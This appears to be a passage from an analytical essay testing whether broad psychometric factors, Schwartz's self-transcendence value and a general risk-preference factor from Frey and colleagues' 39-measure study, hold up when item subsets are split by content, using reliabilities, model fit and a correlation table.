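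Wang and colleagues also combine the 19 values into four broader ones, with alphas between 0.83 and 0.90. Self-transcendence, which covers concern for other people and for nature, has the highest alpha. An alpha of 0.90 implies that two comparable halves of the 18 self-transcendence items correlate at about 0.82, just below the 0.84 needed for a factor to do better than a constant.

The reported fit for self-transcendence is acceptable, with a comparative fit index of 0.93, but it supports a division into six narrower values rather than a single factor. The model has 120 degrees of freedom, the same as a model with six correlated factors, one for each narrower value. A one-factor model of 18 items would have 135. A high alpha is not evidence for a single factor either, because 18 items can produce one even if they measure several related things.

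The next step would be to split self-transcendence by content, putting the nine items on universal concerns in one half and the nine on benevolence and humility in the other. If these halves agreed much less than random halves do, the broader value would be a poor natural latent over the two halves. Alphas alone cannot show this, because they depend only on the average correlation between items.

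### Thirty-nine measures of risk preference

A study of people's willingness to take risks provides better evidence on subsets chosen by content. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 measures to 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin. Twenty-two were "propensity" measures of people's stated attitudes to risk. Nine came from behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries, mostly for real money. The other eight recorded how often people did risky things, such as smoking or gambling.

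The table gives the average correlations within and between the three types, after adjustment for age, sex and study centre.

| | Propensity | Behavioural | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Behavioural | | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Frequency | | | 0.18 |

One can estimate from these averages how well different subsets would agree. If a researcher standardised all 39 measures, split them at random into two halves and summed each half, the two totals would correlate at about 0.73. The totals for the propensity and behavioural measures would correlate at only about 0.29.

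Noise explains some of this disagreement. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 measures of risk preference and estimated an average reliability of 0.61 for propensity measures but only 0.25 for behavioural ones.

But noise cannot fully explain the weak correlations between types, because it also lowers the correlations within each type. If a single factor accounted for all the correlations, the average correlation between propensity and behavioural measures would be at least the square root of 0.20 × 0.08, or about 0.13, but the observed average is 0.06. The frequency measures also correlate less with the other two types than a single factor would imply.

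Frey and colleagues nevertheless extracted a general factor of risk preference, using a model that also allows for narrower factors. According to *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*, a later study that uses their results, the general factor captures 61% of the variance that the model explains, and seven specific factors account for the rest. Among 109 people who repeated the tests six months later, the general factor had a retest reliability of 0.85.

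That is good evidence of a stable trait, but stability over time is different from redundancy. The retest repeated the same kinds of measures, while redundancy requires that different parts of the data reveal the same factor. Frey and colleagues say that the general factor emerged from stated preferences and extended to real-world risky activities, so the behavioural tasks contribute little to it. If one team used only attitude questionnaires and another used only behavioural tasks, their total scores for the same people would share less than a tenth of their variance.
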